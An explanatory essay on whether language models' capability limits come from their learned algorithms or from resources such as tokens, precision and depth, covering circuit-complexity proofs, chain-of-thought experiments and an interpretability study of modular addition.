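# Whether a neural network's capability limits come from its learned algorithm or from its resources

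## The distinction and how to test for it

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its weights, which training adjusts until the outputs fit the training data. Nobody writes the procedure that the trained network follows, and usually nobody knows it in detail. When a network fails at a task, such as adding two long numbers, there are at least two possible explanations. It may have learned a procedure that does not cover the case, or its procedure may cover the case but run out of a resource such as memory, numerical precision or computation steps. Adding memory without retraining will fix the failure if the network is short of memory, but not if its procedure does not cover the case.

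A network's *learned algorithm* is the procedure its trained weights carry out on a class of inputs, whether that is a general rule or a set of partial tricks. Its *resources* are whatever is available for running that procedure.

### Two adding devices

Two hypothetical machines add any two whole numbers of up to four digits correctly and fail on anything longer, so nobody could tell them apart by giving them sums. The first stores the column rule taught in school: add the rightmost digits, write the result, carry if necessary, and move left. The rule needs only 200 stored facts (ten digits by ten digits, with and without a carry), but the machine has scratch space for only four columns. The second machine looks up each sum in a stored table, which has an entry for every pair of numbers from 0 to 9,999, a hundred million in all.

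If each machine is given a stack of paper, the column machine can write down its carries and result digits, so it can add numbers of any length that the paper has room for. The table machine gains nothing, because blank paper doesn't supply the missing entry for 12,345 + 67,890. Someone could use the table to add longer numbers by splitting them into four-digit blocks and looking up each block, but they would have to tell the machine how to carry from one block to the next, which is part of the column rule.

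The argument comes from *Finitary Models of Language Users* (1963), by the psychologist George Miller and the linguist Noam Chomsky. They described a device F that contains the rules of arithmetic but has computing space for only some sums, and a device F\* that an engineer built to compute exactly those sums. The two behave identically, but F improves "without additional instruction" once it has memory aids, while F\* needs a redesign.

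Miller and Chomsky were mainly interested in language. English speakers stumble over "the letter the clerk the firm hired lost arrived", although it follows the rules of English grammar. Miller and Chomsky measured this kind of nesting by a number *m* and showed, for a broad class of grammars, how to build a finite device that uses a given grammar to handle sentences nested up to any chosen depth *m*. More computing space means a larger *m* for the same stored grammar, and for any particular sentence some finite amount of space is enough. This is a stronger claim than that memory helps, because it means the device can handle ever deeper nesting as its space grows.

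In the *added-resource test*, an experimenter keeps the weights fixed, adds one resource, and checks whether the network solves a wider range of cases. A failure that disappears with the added resource is a *resource limit*, while one that ends only when the weights change or someone supplies the procedure is an *algorithm limit*.

The clause about instruction matters because a pocket calculator would also rescue the table machine. The calculator supplies the procedure, so the rescue would not show what the machine had stored. The range of cases the machine solves also has to grow. If a few of its table entries were smudged, a second look at the same four-digit sums would improve its accuracy but would not help it add five-digit numbers. Problem size is therefore the natural measure, and researchers use the term *length generalisation* when a system solves longer instances of a task than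 those in its training.

If a network's range grows when it gets more of a resource and nothing else has changed, it already had the procedure. If the range does not grow, we learn only that this amount of this resource did not help. Performance often reaches a *plateau*, where more of the resource brings little or no gain, and this may reflect a limit of the algorithm or just a shortage of something else. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) argues, by inference to the best explanation, that a failure counts against a capacity only if no equally good explanation of the failure is compatible with having the capacity. Its example is the trouble language models have had counting the r's in "strawberry". A model may receive the word as three chunks ("str", "aw", "berry") rather than as separate letters, a problem that a longer memory would not fix. The paper compares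 this to a limit of perception.

### How a transformer produces text, and what it runs on

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. The software cuts the input into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a fixed stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention lets every position collect information from earlier positions, and a small network then transforms each vector separately. After the last layer, the model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, call this probability, P(token | context), the fundamental unit of the model's computation. A program draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it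 to the text and repeats the process.

A *forward pass* is one trip through the stack, and it has the same depth whether the problem is 2 + 2 or the product of two forty-digit numbers. A standard transformer can therefore take more steps on a harder problem only by generating more tokens. Each new token requires another pass, which can use the tokens already generated. This means the text that a model generates before its answer, its *chain of thought*, serves as both working memory and extra computation.

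| Resource | What it supplies | Can it grow while the weights stay the same? |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | Successive steps within one forward pass | Not in a standard transformer |
| Width and precision | Room in each vector, and the number of digits to which the hardware keeps each value | Width cannot; precision can, within limits |
| Context window | The amount of text, in tokens, that the model can read at once | To some extent, with a risk of worse results beyond the lengths seen in training |
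| Generated tokens | Written working memory and further forward passes | Yes, until the context window is full |
| Attempts | Fresh draws from the same probabilities | Yes |
| Tools | Outside storage, search and exact calculation | Yes, but a tool may bring its own procedure |

Evaluators usually cap the generated tokens with a *token budget*, the number of tokens a model may process or write in one attempt at a task. Two attempts at the same problem can differ because the program draws tokens at random. A common measure is *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of *k* independent attempts is correct.

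Tools require a *scaffold*, the program around the model that prompts it, stores notes, calls the tools and controls what happens next. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls this program a "harness". It compares a bare model's context window to working memory, its weights to long-term knowledge, and the storage a harness adds to a notebook. It also warns that adding a harness changes the unit of analysis from the model to the combined system. That system may have a capacity the model lacks on its own, as when explicit reasoning and verification steps turned failed coordination in the card game Hanabi into reasonable play. Whether such a gain comes from something the model already had or something the harness's programmer put in depends on what the added steps contain.

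### Whether a network's memory can grow at all

Device F keeps its rules separate from its scratch space. Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, argued that neural networks have no such separation. They compared networks with the Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which follows a fixed list of instructions and reads and writes on a tape. Lengthening the tape doesn't change the instructions. The networks they discussed store memories in the activity of their units and the weights between them. To enlarge that memory, an engineer must add units and connect them, which produces a different machine. They concluded that networks "cannot, by their very nature, support an expandable memory". If that is right, the added-resource test cannot be applied to networks, because every enlargement is a redesign and every network is therefore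 a case of F\*.

Fodor and Pylyshyn thought human minds were different. Speakers do better with more time, stronger motivation or pencil and paper, and it seems natural to hold that these change the memory and attention available to them but not their knowledge of the language. The psychologists David Rumelhart and James McClelland, leading advocates of neural networks at the time, had argued that a theory of the mind doesn't need an unlimited capacity for nested sentences, because people handle them so badly. Fodor and Pylyshyn answered that a shortage of resources would produce this trouble, and that people easily handle other sentences built by repeating a rule, such as the nursery rhyme about the house that Jack built. They also granted that no argument from first principles settles whether finite performance reflects a finite capacity or an unbounded one limited by resources.

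Their objection still holds for layers and width, because a wider or deeper transformer has new weights. But generated text sits outside the network, which reads it through the context window and extends it one token at a time, using the same weights for ten tokens or ten thousand. The text is therefore close to a tape, and files and code interpreters lengthen it further. Depth can also grow in some experimental designs. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes a model called Huginn-0125 that runs its vectors through the same layers repeatedly before it produces a token. In one test sentence, someone makes lamps by putting glow sticks in jars and has to buy larger jars because the (blank) were too big. With few repetitions, the model favours "jars" for the blank. With more, it switches to "glow sticks", using the same weights and without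 generating any intermediate text.

The answer is only partial. A context window has a limited length, whereas a Turing machine's tape can always be extended. A Turing machine also reads only the cell in front of it, while attention has to pick the relevant token out of thousands and is not guaranteed to do so as well at ten thousand tokens as at a hundred. Fodor and Pylyshyn anticipated this argument. They agreed that a network can implement a Turing machine, but thought this conceded their case, because the Turing machine would then be the account of thinking and the network would be its hardware. Their reply bears on their thesis about the mind, but the added-resource test requires only fixed weights and a memory that grows.

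### Competence and performance in language models

Linguists call the underlying knowledge *competence* and the behaviour on a particular occasion *performance*. Device F's competence is addition, and its performance is the sums it gets right. Researchers disagree about whether the distinction applies to language models.

The linguist Roni Katzir denied in 2023 that this distinction applies to language models. Hu and Levy quote him as writing that when language models fail, "it is their competence that is at fault". They reconstruct his reasoning to be that a model's next-token probabilities follow from its architecture, its weights and the preceding text, and that the model computes them in full every time, without interruption. A person who misreads a sentence can go back and recover, but on Katzir's account, more time and resources would not help a language model.

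Hu and Levy proposed that a model's competence lies in the probabilities it assigns to words, and its performance in its answers to questions. For the opening "The keys to the cabinet", one can compare the probabilities the model gives to "are" and "is", or ask it in words what comes next. Across four experiments with six models, measuring the probabilities directly nearly always gave the best results, and the two methods agreed less the further the question departed from plain next-word prediction. A model can thus carry information that its answers don't show. The models were small or are now old, and the strongest came from the GPT-3.5 family. This gap also differs from the one between F and its scratch space, because it came from the additional task the question imposed and not from a shortage of resources.

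Millière and Rathkopf come closer to Miller and Chomsky. They define competence without reference to knowledge, as the computational capacity to meet a standard under ideal conditions, and they name several factors that can hide it. One is a mismatch in task demands. In one comparison, humans did better than language models on nested sentences, but only the humans had received instructions, practice and feedback. When Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better. Another factor is a computational bottleneck, such as a small token budget, where a model fails a problem but solves it once it is allowed to write a longer chain of thought.

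Millière and Rathkopf add interference as another reason a network can fail at a task despite having a general algorithm for it. Small transformers that learn clock-style addition, where the count starts again from zero after a fixed number, can form a general circuit for the task while memorised answers still corrupt the output, until later training removes them. This case is awkward for the added-resource test. The network has the general algorithm and lacks no resource, but the failure ends only when the weights change, so the test would classify this as an algorithm limit. Millière and Rathkopf count any general method of addition as competence, however little it resembles the human one, but not a giant table of memorised sums.

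Katzir's premise is correct for a single forward pass, which always runs to its end, but not for a model that can write before it answers. Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave models shuffled statements such as "Amy is in front of Bob" that together place people in a line, followed by a yes-or-no question about the two people at the ends. The rule is the same for 4 people as for 1,024. With reasoning switched off, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 answered 77.1% of questions correctly over this range, where guessing would give 50%. At its highest reasoning setting, writing about 2,000 tokens on average, it reached 99.9%. At the low setting, its consistency across equivalent wordings dropped to 78% at 1,024 people, while the medium and high settings stayed near perfect. More written computation increased the problem size the model could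 handle reliably, as it would for device F.

The boundary remained at the high setting, where the model scored 94% on one wording and 65% on an equivalent one with 2,048 people, even though it had room to finish its answers. That batch also presented the statements differently, so length alone may not explain the result. Jiang and Zhai conclude that a finite test can expose a failure of competence but cannot prove competence.

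### Why finite behaviour does not identify a rule

Their caution has a well-known philosophical counterpart in the work of Saul Kripke, who published an interpretation of Wittgenstein on rules in 1982. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in *Rule-Following and Intentionality*, retells his example. Suppose that someone has only ever added numbers below 57 and now answers "125" to 68 + 57. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" this person has always meant a different function, "quus":

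x quus y = x + y if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise.

Every past answer fits quus as well as it fits addition. Testing larger sums doesn't settle which function is being computed, because for any largest sum tested, some other function agrees with addition up to that point and differs afterwards. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) applies this argument to language models. The training data and any finite test, even one with problems longer than those in training, correspond to past use. The table machine is a quus machine with its boundary at 9,999.

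A natural reply appeals to what the person would answer with a larger memory and a longer life, which is the added-resource test as a thought experiment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality* object that for some sums the person would need a brain the size of the universe. No nearby possible world contains such a brain, so it is unclear what could make a statement about the person's answer true. Part of this difficulty does not arise for networks, because an experimenter can actually double the token budget and see how the network's answers change, though only a finite number of times.

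Behaviour can still rule out particular explanations of how a network gets its answers. A table of all sums of two twenty-digit numbers would need about 10⁴⁰ entries, far more than any network can store, so a network that reliably adds random twenty-digit numbers can't be using one, but it could be using a collection of tricks that happens to work at that length. Jiang and Zhai point out such a trick in their task. The question is always about the two ends of the line, and the person at the front is ahead of everybody, so one statement that mentions that person gives the answer. A model could therefore be right for any *n* without working out the order.

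Barman and colleagues suggest looking at how a system fails. A system that has the rule should decline gradually as memory or precision runs out, so they read a sudden collapse on problems beyond the training range as a sign that the rule is missing. That inference is weak, because the column machine has the rule and still fails at the fifth digit as abruptly as the table machine does. Giving the two machines paper to work on would tell them apart, as would looking inside them. Van Duijn and colleagues rank the kinds of evidence from weakest to strongest: behaviour, what a network's internal activity encodes, and whether the network causally uses what it encodes. The last kind is scarce, they say, partly because it requires access to the weights.

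### Learned habits and unreliable steps

Miller and Chomsky assumed that F would use its memory aids, but a neural network has to learn to use them. Millière and Rathkopf note that reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 get additional training, typically on examples of written reasoning and then by reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that a program can check. This training teaches them to use a long chain of thought effectively. A model without it might know the column rule and still waste a large token budget because it never learned to write down its carries. By the definitions above, this is an algorithm limit because the weights have to change, even though the model already has the rule for addition.

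Evaluators try to get around the problem by *elicitation*, which means using better prompts, worked examples or a little further training to make a model show the most it can do. But a worked example can either remind the model to use the paper or give it the procedure, and evaluators can't tell which from the score.

Unreliable steps are harder to classify. Suppose the column machine has all the paper it needs but miswrites one column in a hundred. Its *per-step reliability*, the chance that it carries out one step correctly, is 0.99, so it gets five-column sums right 95% of the time and hundred-column sums 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). It fails at most long sums even though it has the right rule and enough memory. Zhang (2025) describes language models in roughly this way in *Comprehension Without Competence*. They often state correct principles without reliably applying them, which he attributes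 to execution rather than missing knowledge.

To test execution directly, Barman and colleagues put a digit-by-digit rule for addition in the prompt and asked models to write out every intermediate state and then the sum, with 100 problems at each length. The open-weight model Qwen3-32B got 90% of the sums right at five digits and 39% at thirty-five. If every step failed at the same rate, 90% at five digits would imply a per-step reliability of about 0.98 and predict 48% at thirty-five, not far from the actual 39%. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct fell from 82% to zero over the same range, but the same calculation predicts 25%. A constant error rate could explain most of Qwen's decline, but not Llama's.

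The explanation is weak even for Qwen. Of its 90 correct five-digit sums, only 24 came with a correct sequence of states. The model reached most of its right answers without properly carrying out the rule in the prompt, so the score for sums does not measure how reliably it executes the rule. Counting only those 24 gives a per-step reliability of about 0.75, and at that rate almost no run of thirty-five steps would succeed.

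If slips are random, whether they count as a resource limit depends on the resource. A larger token budget lets the machine attempt longer sums but also gives it more chances to slip. More attempts help, provided that someone can recognise a clean run. With a reliability of 0.99 per step, five independent attempts at a hundred-step sum include at least one clean run about 90% of the time. At a thousand steps, about one attempt in 23,000 is clean.

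## What proofs say a fixed-size network can compute

A proof can cover every possible setting of a network's weights, whereas an experiment on a trained network tests only the weights that training found. If no setting lets a network of a given kind solve a task, better training cannot help, and the network fails because it lacks resources. Most proofs about transformers come from circuit complexity, the branch of computer science that studies how many logic gates a problem needs and how many layers of gates a signal has to cross.

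### Why a single forward pass is shallow

A transformer that answers immediately with a single token has only one forward pass to compute the answer. A longer input gives each layer more positions to process, but the layer processes them in parallel. He, Fan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ceiling of a Task* that information travels at most L steps in one pass through a network with L layers.

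Some tasks seem to need more steps as they get longer. *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (2026) describes a shell game in which a ball starts under one of five cups, a series of moves rearranges the cups, and the player has to say which cup hides the ball. A computer can follow the moves one at a time, but it is quicker to combine neighbouring moves in pairs, since two moves in a row amount to a single rearrangement of the cups. The computer then combines the results in pairs, and so on until one rearrangement is left. A thousand moves take ten rounds, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024, and a million take twenty. *Self-Conditioning Enables Deep Sequential Reasoning in Flow Matching* (2026) uses this pairing method to show that the necessary depth grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of moves. The number of rounds still grows slowly as moves are added,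 while the number of layers in a fixed-size network stays the same.

Other tasks look just as sequential but need no extra depth. To find the remainder when a long sum is divided by 3, a network can count how often each number occurs, in parallel and in any order. The moves in the shell game can't be reordered this way.

### The TC⁰ bound

TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits of *threshold gates* can solve in a fixed number of parallel steps. Each gate takes any number of yes-or-no inputs and outputs yes if at least *k* of them are yes. The number of gates can grow with the input length *n*, but no faster than some fixed power of *n*, and the number of gate layers must be the same for every *n*.

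Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that log-precision transformers can solve only problems in TC⁰. "Log precision" means that each number inside the network has a number of bits proportional to log *n*, where *n* is the input length. That is enough to point to any position in the input, and for a million tokens log *n* is about 20 bits. Their follow-up, *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* (2022), shows that threshold circuits of fixed depth can compute the embedding, the attention, the activation block and the output, so a circuit for a fixed number of layers also has a fixed depth. Attention is the part that needs threshold gates, because it averages over many numbers, according to Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026). Greater precision would not help much, since *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (Chiang,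 2024) extends the bound to precision far beyond anything practical.

TC⁰ is large enough to include sums with remainders and the multiplication of whole numbers, so the theorem does not explain why training often fails to find a method for multiplication, a problem the next section covers. The shell game, however, probably lies outside TC⁰. In the 1980s David Barrington proved that composing permutations of five items is *complete* for a class called NC¹, whose circuits use two-input gates and have a depth proportional to log *n*. If TC⁰ circuits could solve the shell game at every length, they could therefore solve everything in NC¹, and the two classes would be equal. Most researchers conjecture that they differ. The argument needs at least five items because permutations of four or fewer allow shortcuts of constant depth.

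Under similar conjectures, Merrill and Sabharwal listed other problems that a log-precision transformer cannot solve without error at every input length, including systems of linear equations and planning. They speculated that any architecture as parallel as the transformer will have similar limits, and that this may be an inherent weakness of scaling up. They also noted that their theorem does not cover a model that reads its own earlier output. A reasoning model does this whenever it writes before answering.

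### What generated tokens add

Suppose a model playing the shell game with five cups writes down their arrangement after every move. Each forward pass then only has to combine one arrangement with one move. Five cups have 120 possible arrangements, so a table of 120 by 120 entries covers every case. Each pass is as shallow as before, but it starts from the previous pass's result. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that generating *T* tokens raises the number of possible serial computations to *T*, and that a number of tokens proportional to *n* is enough to compose *n* permutations of five items.

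Feng and colleagues had already shown in 2023 that chain of thought lets a fixed-depth network solve problems it could not solve directly. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) attributes this to the added sequential steps. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) then worked out how the gain depends on the chain's length. The table gives the main results as Kolaitis and Sengupta collect them. Some assume an idealised form of attention that averages only over the highest-scoring positions.

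| Generated tokens for an input of length *n* | For *n* = 1,000 | What a log-precision transformer can compute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | At most TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log *n* | About 10 | Still at most TC⁰ |
| Proportional to *n* | About 1,000 | Anything a finite-state machine can, including the shell game, but nothing that needs more than quadratic time |
| Polynomial in *n* | For example, 1,000,000 | Exactly the class P, the problems that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time |
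| Unlimited | No cap | Anything a Turing machine can |

A short chain therefore adds no computational power in this asymptotic sense. For the shell game, the proofs suggest that the number of tokens allowed has to grow roughly in proportion to the number of moves.

These bounds apply only to perfect solutions, so a network that fails on a few inputs could still be right 99% of the time. He and colleagues partly closed this gap. They define the *ceiling* of a task as the best average accuracy that a circuit of fixed depth can reach on it. For a version of the shell game with 60 possible arrangements, the ceiling on very long inputs is 1 in 60, the same as guessing. At log precision, this also depends on the conjecture that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, since otherwise a shallow circuit would solve the game. They proved that if an experimenter replaces a model's finished chain of thought with something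 that does not depend on its contents, accuracy drops to the ceiling or below, however the model was trained.

They also trained small transformers, most with four layers, on sequences of 8 to 128 permutations. The networks that learned to write the running product solved every length, but their accuracy fell to chance when the experimenters erased it. Networks without a chain did well on short sequences, but their accuracy dropped sharply on longer ones, and deeper networks stayed accurate at greater lengths. On the mathematics benchmarks MATH-500 and AIME, erasing the chain lowered the accuracy of open reasoning models by 52 to 82 percentage points. The drop shows that these models relied on their chains, but nobody knows the highest accuracy possible without one, and a model trained to answer directly might do better.

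### Filler tokens and repeated layers

A chain of thought gives a network more positions to compute in and lets it build on earlier results. Filler tokens, also called padding, provide only the extra positions. They are blanks appended to the input, and they give every layer more positions to compute in without passing any result back to the first layer. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) restates a theorem by Merrill and Sabharwal that fixed-depth transformers with a polynomial number of filler tokens can solve exactly the problems in TC⁰. So filler tokens can help a network that is short of workspace, and may raise it to the TC⁰ bound, but not beyond it.

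Repeating layers has the opposite effect. A *looped* transformer, such as Huginn-0125, sends its vectors through the same block of layers several times. *Looped Transformers* (2026) shows that, with enough padding, a number of loops proportional to log *n* expands what the network can compute from TC⁰ to a larger class, TC¹, which contains NC¹ and therefore the shell game. A thousand moves would take some constant multiple of ten loops, whereas the written method uses about a thousand tokens. Looping takes fewer steps because each loop updates every position at once, while each generated token adds a single symbol.

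*Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (2026) tested a related design that feeds internal vectors back into the network as it moves along the sequence. Its two-layer networks, with only about two million parameters, learned to compose permutations of five items at every length in the training range, while a standard transformer of the same depth did not. Because each design was trained separately, this is evidence about what added depth makes possible. It does not test the effect of giving more resources to a network whose weights are held fixed.

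### The assumptions behind Turing completeness

If a transformer can generate an unlimited number of tokens, some setting of its weights can imitate any Turing machine. Pérez, Barceló and Marinkovic published a well-known proof of this in 2021. Kolaitis and Sengupta describe the idea behind such proofs. The transformer cannot store the machine's endless tape, so it writes out a history of the computation step by step. To find the symbol under the machine's head, it adds up all past head movements to get the current position, finds the last step when the head was there, and looks up what the machine wrote.

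Pérez and colleagues assumed numbers of arbitrary precision and *hard attention*, which selects only the positions with the highest score. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) quotes their caveat that "Transformers with fixed precision are not Turing complete." Later authors weakened these assumptions. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that Jiang, Hahn and colleagues proved in 2026 that log precision is enough with softmax attention, which real models use. But the number of tokens must still be unlimited, so the context window can never fill up and precision must keep rising, though slowly.

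A deployed model has a fixed window and a fixed number of bits, so it can be in only finitely many states. That technically makes it a finite-state machine, but so are a laptop and Miller and Chomsky's column machine with any real stack of paper. The theorem is useful because it shows that weights exist with which the network needs only a longer tape to handle longer computations. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought neural networks could not have this separation between rules and memory. However, the theorists choose these weights by hand, and such a simulation works only if every lookup succeeds over a history that grows with each step.

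### Precision and the merging of counts

Attention computes weighted averages, and averages of long inputs get hard to tell apart. Suppose that an input has *n* tokens, the first of which carries the value 1 and the others 0, and that attention gives all of them equal weight. The average is 1/*n*, from which a later layer could recover the count. One more token changes it to 1/(*n* + 1), a relative drop of

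(1/*n* − 1/(*n* + 1)) ÷ (1/*n*) = 1/(*n* + 1).

Many language models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps eight significant binary digits. Neighbouring bfloat16 values differ by between one part in 128 and one part in 256, so a network that stores a count *n* as 1/*n* begins to confuse consecutive counts when *n* is in roughly that range. The first two counts it cannot distinguish are 190 and 191, because 1/190 and 1/191 both round to 172/32,768. Near *n* = 1,000, each stored value stands for seven or eight different counts. In the 32-bit format, which keeps 24 significant binary digits, the problem starts only at around ten million. A bfloat16 network that stored *n* itself would be exact up to 256 but would round 257 to 256.

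Barbero and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Need Glasses!*, called this kind of merging *representational collapse*. They proved that some pairs of different inputs produce final vectors that are arbitrarily close together. Once the hardware rounds both vectors to the same numbers, the model must respond to both inputs identically, which causes errors in counting and copying. In *How Numerical Precision Affects Mathematical Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs*, Feng and colleagues (2024) proved that a transformer with a constant number of bits of precision can add a long list of numbers, or multiply two long ones, only if its size grows faster than any polynomial in the length of the input. At log precision, a far smaller network is enough. In their experiments, lower precision also hurt performance on such tasks.

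According to the survey by Kolaitis and Sengupta, a transformer with a constant number of bits of precision cannot spread its attention evenly over ever longer inputs. Its power therefore falls from TC⁰ to AC⁰, a class whose circuits lack threshold gates and cannot decide, at every length, whether most of the bits in a string are ones. A chain of thought must be longer than about log *n* tokens to overcome this limit, and the result of Li and colleagues on permutations shows that a long enough chain works even at constant precision. Writing intermediate results as tokens avoids the rounding error that comes with averaging over many inputs.

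The calculation with 190 and 191 does not predict where any particular model stops counting, because it assumes that the network keeps the whole count in one number. A vector has thousands of numbers, so a network could learn to keep the hundreds in one and the units in another, or it could write the running count out as text. The counting failures measured in deployed models, which a later section describes, may or may not come from rounding. One way to check is to run the same weights in 32-bit arithmetic and see whether the model counts further, which would mean that it was short of precision.

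### Weights that exist and weights that training finds

An upper bound such as TC⁰ applies to all weights, so it limits whatever training might produce. A proof that a transformer can do something shows only that suitable weights exist. Merrill and Sabharwal note that their chain-of-thought results do not imply that transformers can learn to use the extra steps effectively.

Lee (2026), in *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models*, asked the language model Qwen3.8-27B to combine series of permutations of five items. Without visible reasoning, it answered only 3 of 100 questions correctly even when the series had just two permutations. It typically gave the latest permutation as the result. The TC⁰ bound cannot explain this failure, because the bound concerns unlimited lengths, and a table with 14,400 entries (120 × 120) covers every pair. When the model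 wrote out intermediate steps, it answered 96 of 100 correctly. By the added-resource test this was a resource limit, but training could also remove it. The small networks of He and colleagues handled short sequences in a single pass because they had been trained to do exactly that.

With reasoning, the model stayed accurate on much longer series. It got every test right at 8, 16 and 32 permutations, and the final state right in 24 of 25 tests at 64. It tracked the whole series correctly in 6 of 8 tests at 128 permutations and in 1 of 4 at 256. None of these runs reached the output limit. The samples are small, but the decline looks more like accumulated errors than a lack of space.

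Lee also gave ten models a more familiar version of the task, in which five people swap rooms up to 1,000 times. Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each solved all five of the longest documents by reasoning alone. Sonnet's median chain grew from 3,092 tokens for 100 swaps to 9,037 for 300 and 27,661 for 1,000. That is about 30 tokens per swap throughout, the proportional growth expected from the theory. Four other models solved none of the five. One of them, Nemotron-3-Ultra, reached its cap of 32,768 tokens every time without answering, so a larger budget might have helped. Another, Qwen3.5-397B, returned the starting rooms. The theorems treat all of these transformers alike because they don't cover which weights a company's training will produce.

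### How far the proofs reach

The theorems are asymptotic, meaning they describe what happens once the input is long enough, and how long that is depends on the network. If a model could spend a few layers on each round of pairing in the shell game's tree, sixty layers might handle many thousands of moves in one pass. Nobody has trained a language model to do that, but the TC⁰ bound does not rule it out. For any single input length, some network is large enough to solve the task, if only by storing a table of answers.

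The claim that the shell game lies outside TC⁰ also depends on a conjecture that is far from proven. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that nobody has ruled out that TC⁰ equals P, in which case a fixed number of parallel steps would be enough for every problem solvable in polynomial time. According to *Every Layer Counts* (2026), it is not even known whether threshold circuits of some larger constant depth can compute more than those of depth three.

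Widely held conjectures in this field are sometimes disproved. In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof that the exponential time hypothesis is false. This hypothesis held that 3-SAT, a standard problem about satisfying logical conditions, takes exponential time to solve. Researchers had used it as a premise for many other hardness results, as the blog Computational Complexity recounts in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The separation of TC⁰ from NC¹ has been neither proved nor disproved, and in November 2026 Lee still called it the standard conjecture. Anthropic proved another famous separation that month, VP ≠ VNP, which concerns circuits that add and multiply. But the blog's post on that result, *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), explains that it provides no technique for separating the traditional classes.

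These conditions are easy to overlook when a theorem is used to explain a test score. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* states that "transformers are provably unable to compute parity regardless of scale", and connects this with results on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Parity is whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. The impossibility proofs apply to transformers with hard attention that selects a single position, and to transformers with a constant number of bits of precision. Li and colleagues proved that a transformer with log precision and vectors that widen with the input can solve every problem in TC⁰. That includes parity, which is the remainder when the sum of the bits is divided by 2. So the claim fails if "scale" includes width and precision. It also fails if the model may write intermediate results, because it can then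 keep a running parity by writing one bit per input bit.

The constant-precision theorem covers the paper's models, which run at a fixed 16 bits, but only as the input length grows without bound. It doesn't establish what they can compute on a science question a few dozen words long.

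## Reading the algorithm inside a network: arithmetic

Proofs cover every possible setting of the weights, so they don't establish which procedure a particular trained network uses. Researchers who have the weights can look for that procedure directly, because software can record all of the network's *activations*, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. Arithmetic suits this work because answers are easy to check and people already know several procedures that a network might have learned.

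### Probes, interventions and ablations

A *probe* is a small model, often just a weighted sum, that a researcher trains to read some quantity from a network's activations. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, trained probes on Llama3-8B, a 32-layer open-weight language model, as it completed prompts such as "226 − 68 =". Each probe took the activation vector at one layer and one position and classified the answer as one of 1,000 possibilities. The probes were accurate only at the last position and only from layer 16 onwards, which suggests that the later layers produce the answer.

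A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. If a vector contains both 226 and 68, a powerful enough probe could do the subtraction itself, which is a reason to prefer simple probes. Even a simple probe may detect a quantity that has no effect on later computation. To test whether the network uses the quantity, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes too.

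One such intervention is *activation patching*. Nikankin and colleagues ran the model on "21 + 17 =" and saved its activations. They then ran it on "226 − 68 =" but replaced one component's activations with the saved ones. If this makes 158 less likely and 38 more likely, the component plays a part in the calculation. An *ablation* removes a component's contribution by setting its activations to zero or to their average over many prompts. The components identified by patching form a *circuit*, which kept 96% of the model's performance when the researchers set the activations of all other components to their averages.

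### A clock with 113 hours

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, gave an early and unusually complete account of a procedure learned by a neural network. They trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, so the count returns to 0 after 112. They used 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs for training. The network first memorised these pairs, and after about 10,000 passes through the data it began to get nearly all the others right.

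The network adds numbers by turning them into angles. On an ordinary clock each hour is 30°, so 8 is at 240° and 7 is at 210°. Together they make 450°, a full turn plus 90°, and the hand points to 3. This is correct, because 8 + 7 = 15 = 12 + 3. The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, and combines two angles with the identities

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y.

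For 240° and 210°, the first line gives 0.43 − 0.43 = 0 and the second gives 0.75 + 0.25 = 1. The angle with cosine 0 and sine 1 is 90°, or 3 o'clock.

The network then scores every possible answer *c* by the cosine of the angle between *c* and the sum, which is 1 for the right answer. The hours on either side of the right answer would score 0.87 on a 12-hour clock, but 0.998 on a 113-hour clock, which is hard to tell from 1. The network therefore adds up the scores from five clocks, whose hands advance 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 places for each unit. If all five clocks count equally, the right answer scores 5, and the numbers just above and below it score about −2.

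Nanda and colleagues tested this account by replacing 433 of the network's 512 neurons with the corresponding formulas, which left its accuracy unchanged. Removing any one of the five frequencies made performance worse, while removing everything else from the output improved it. Six frequencies can be read from the vectors that represent the input numbers, but later parts of the network make significant use of only five.

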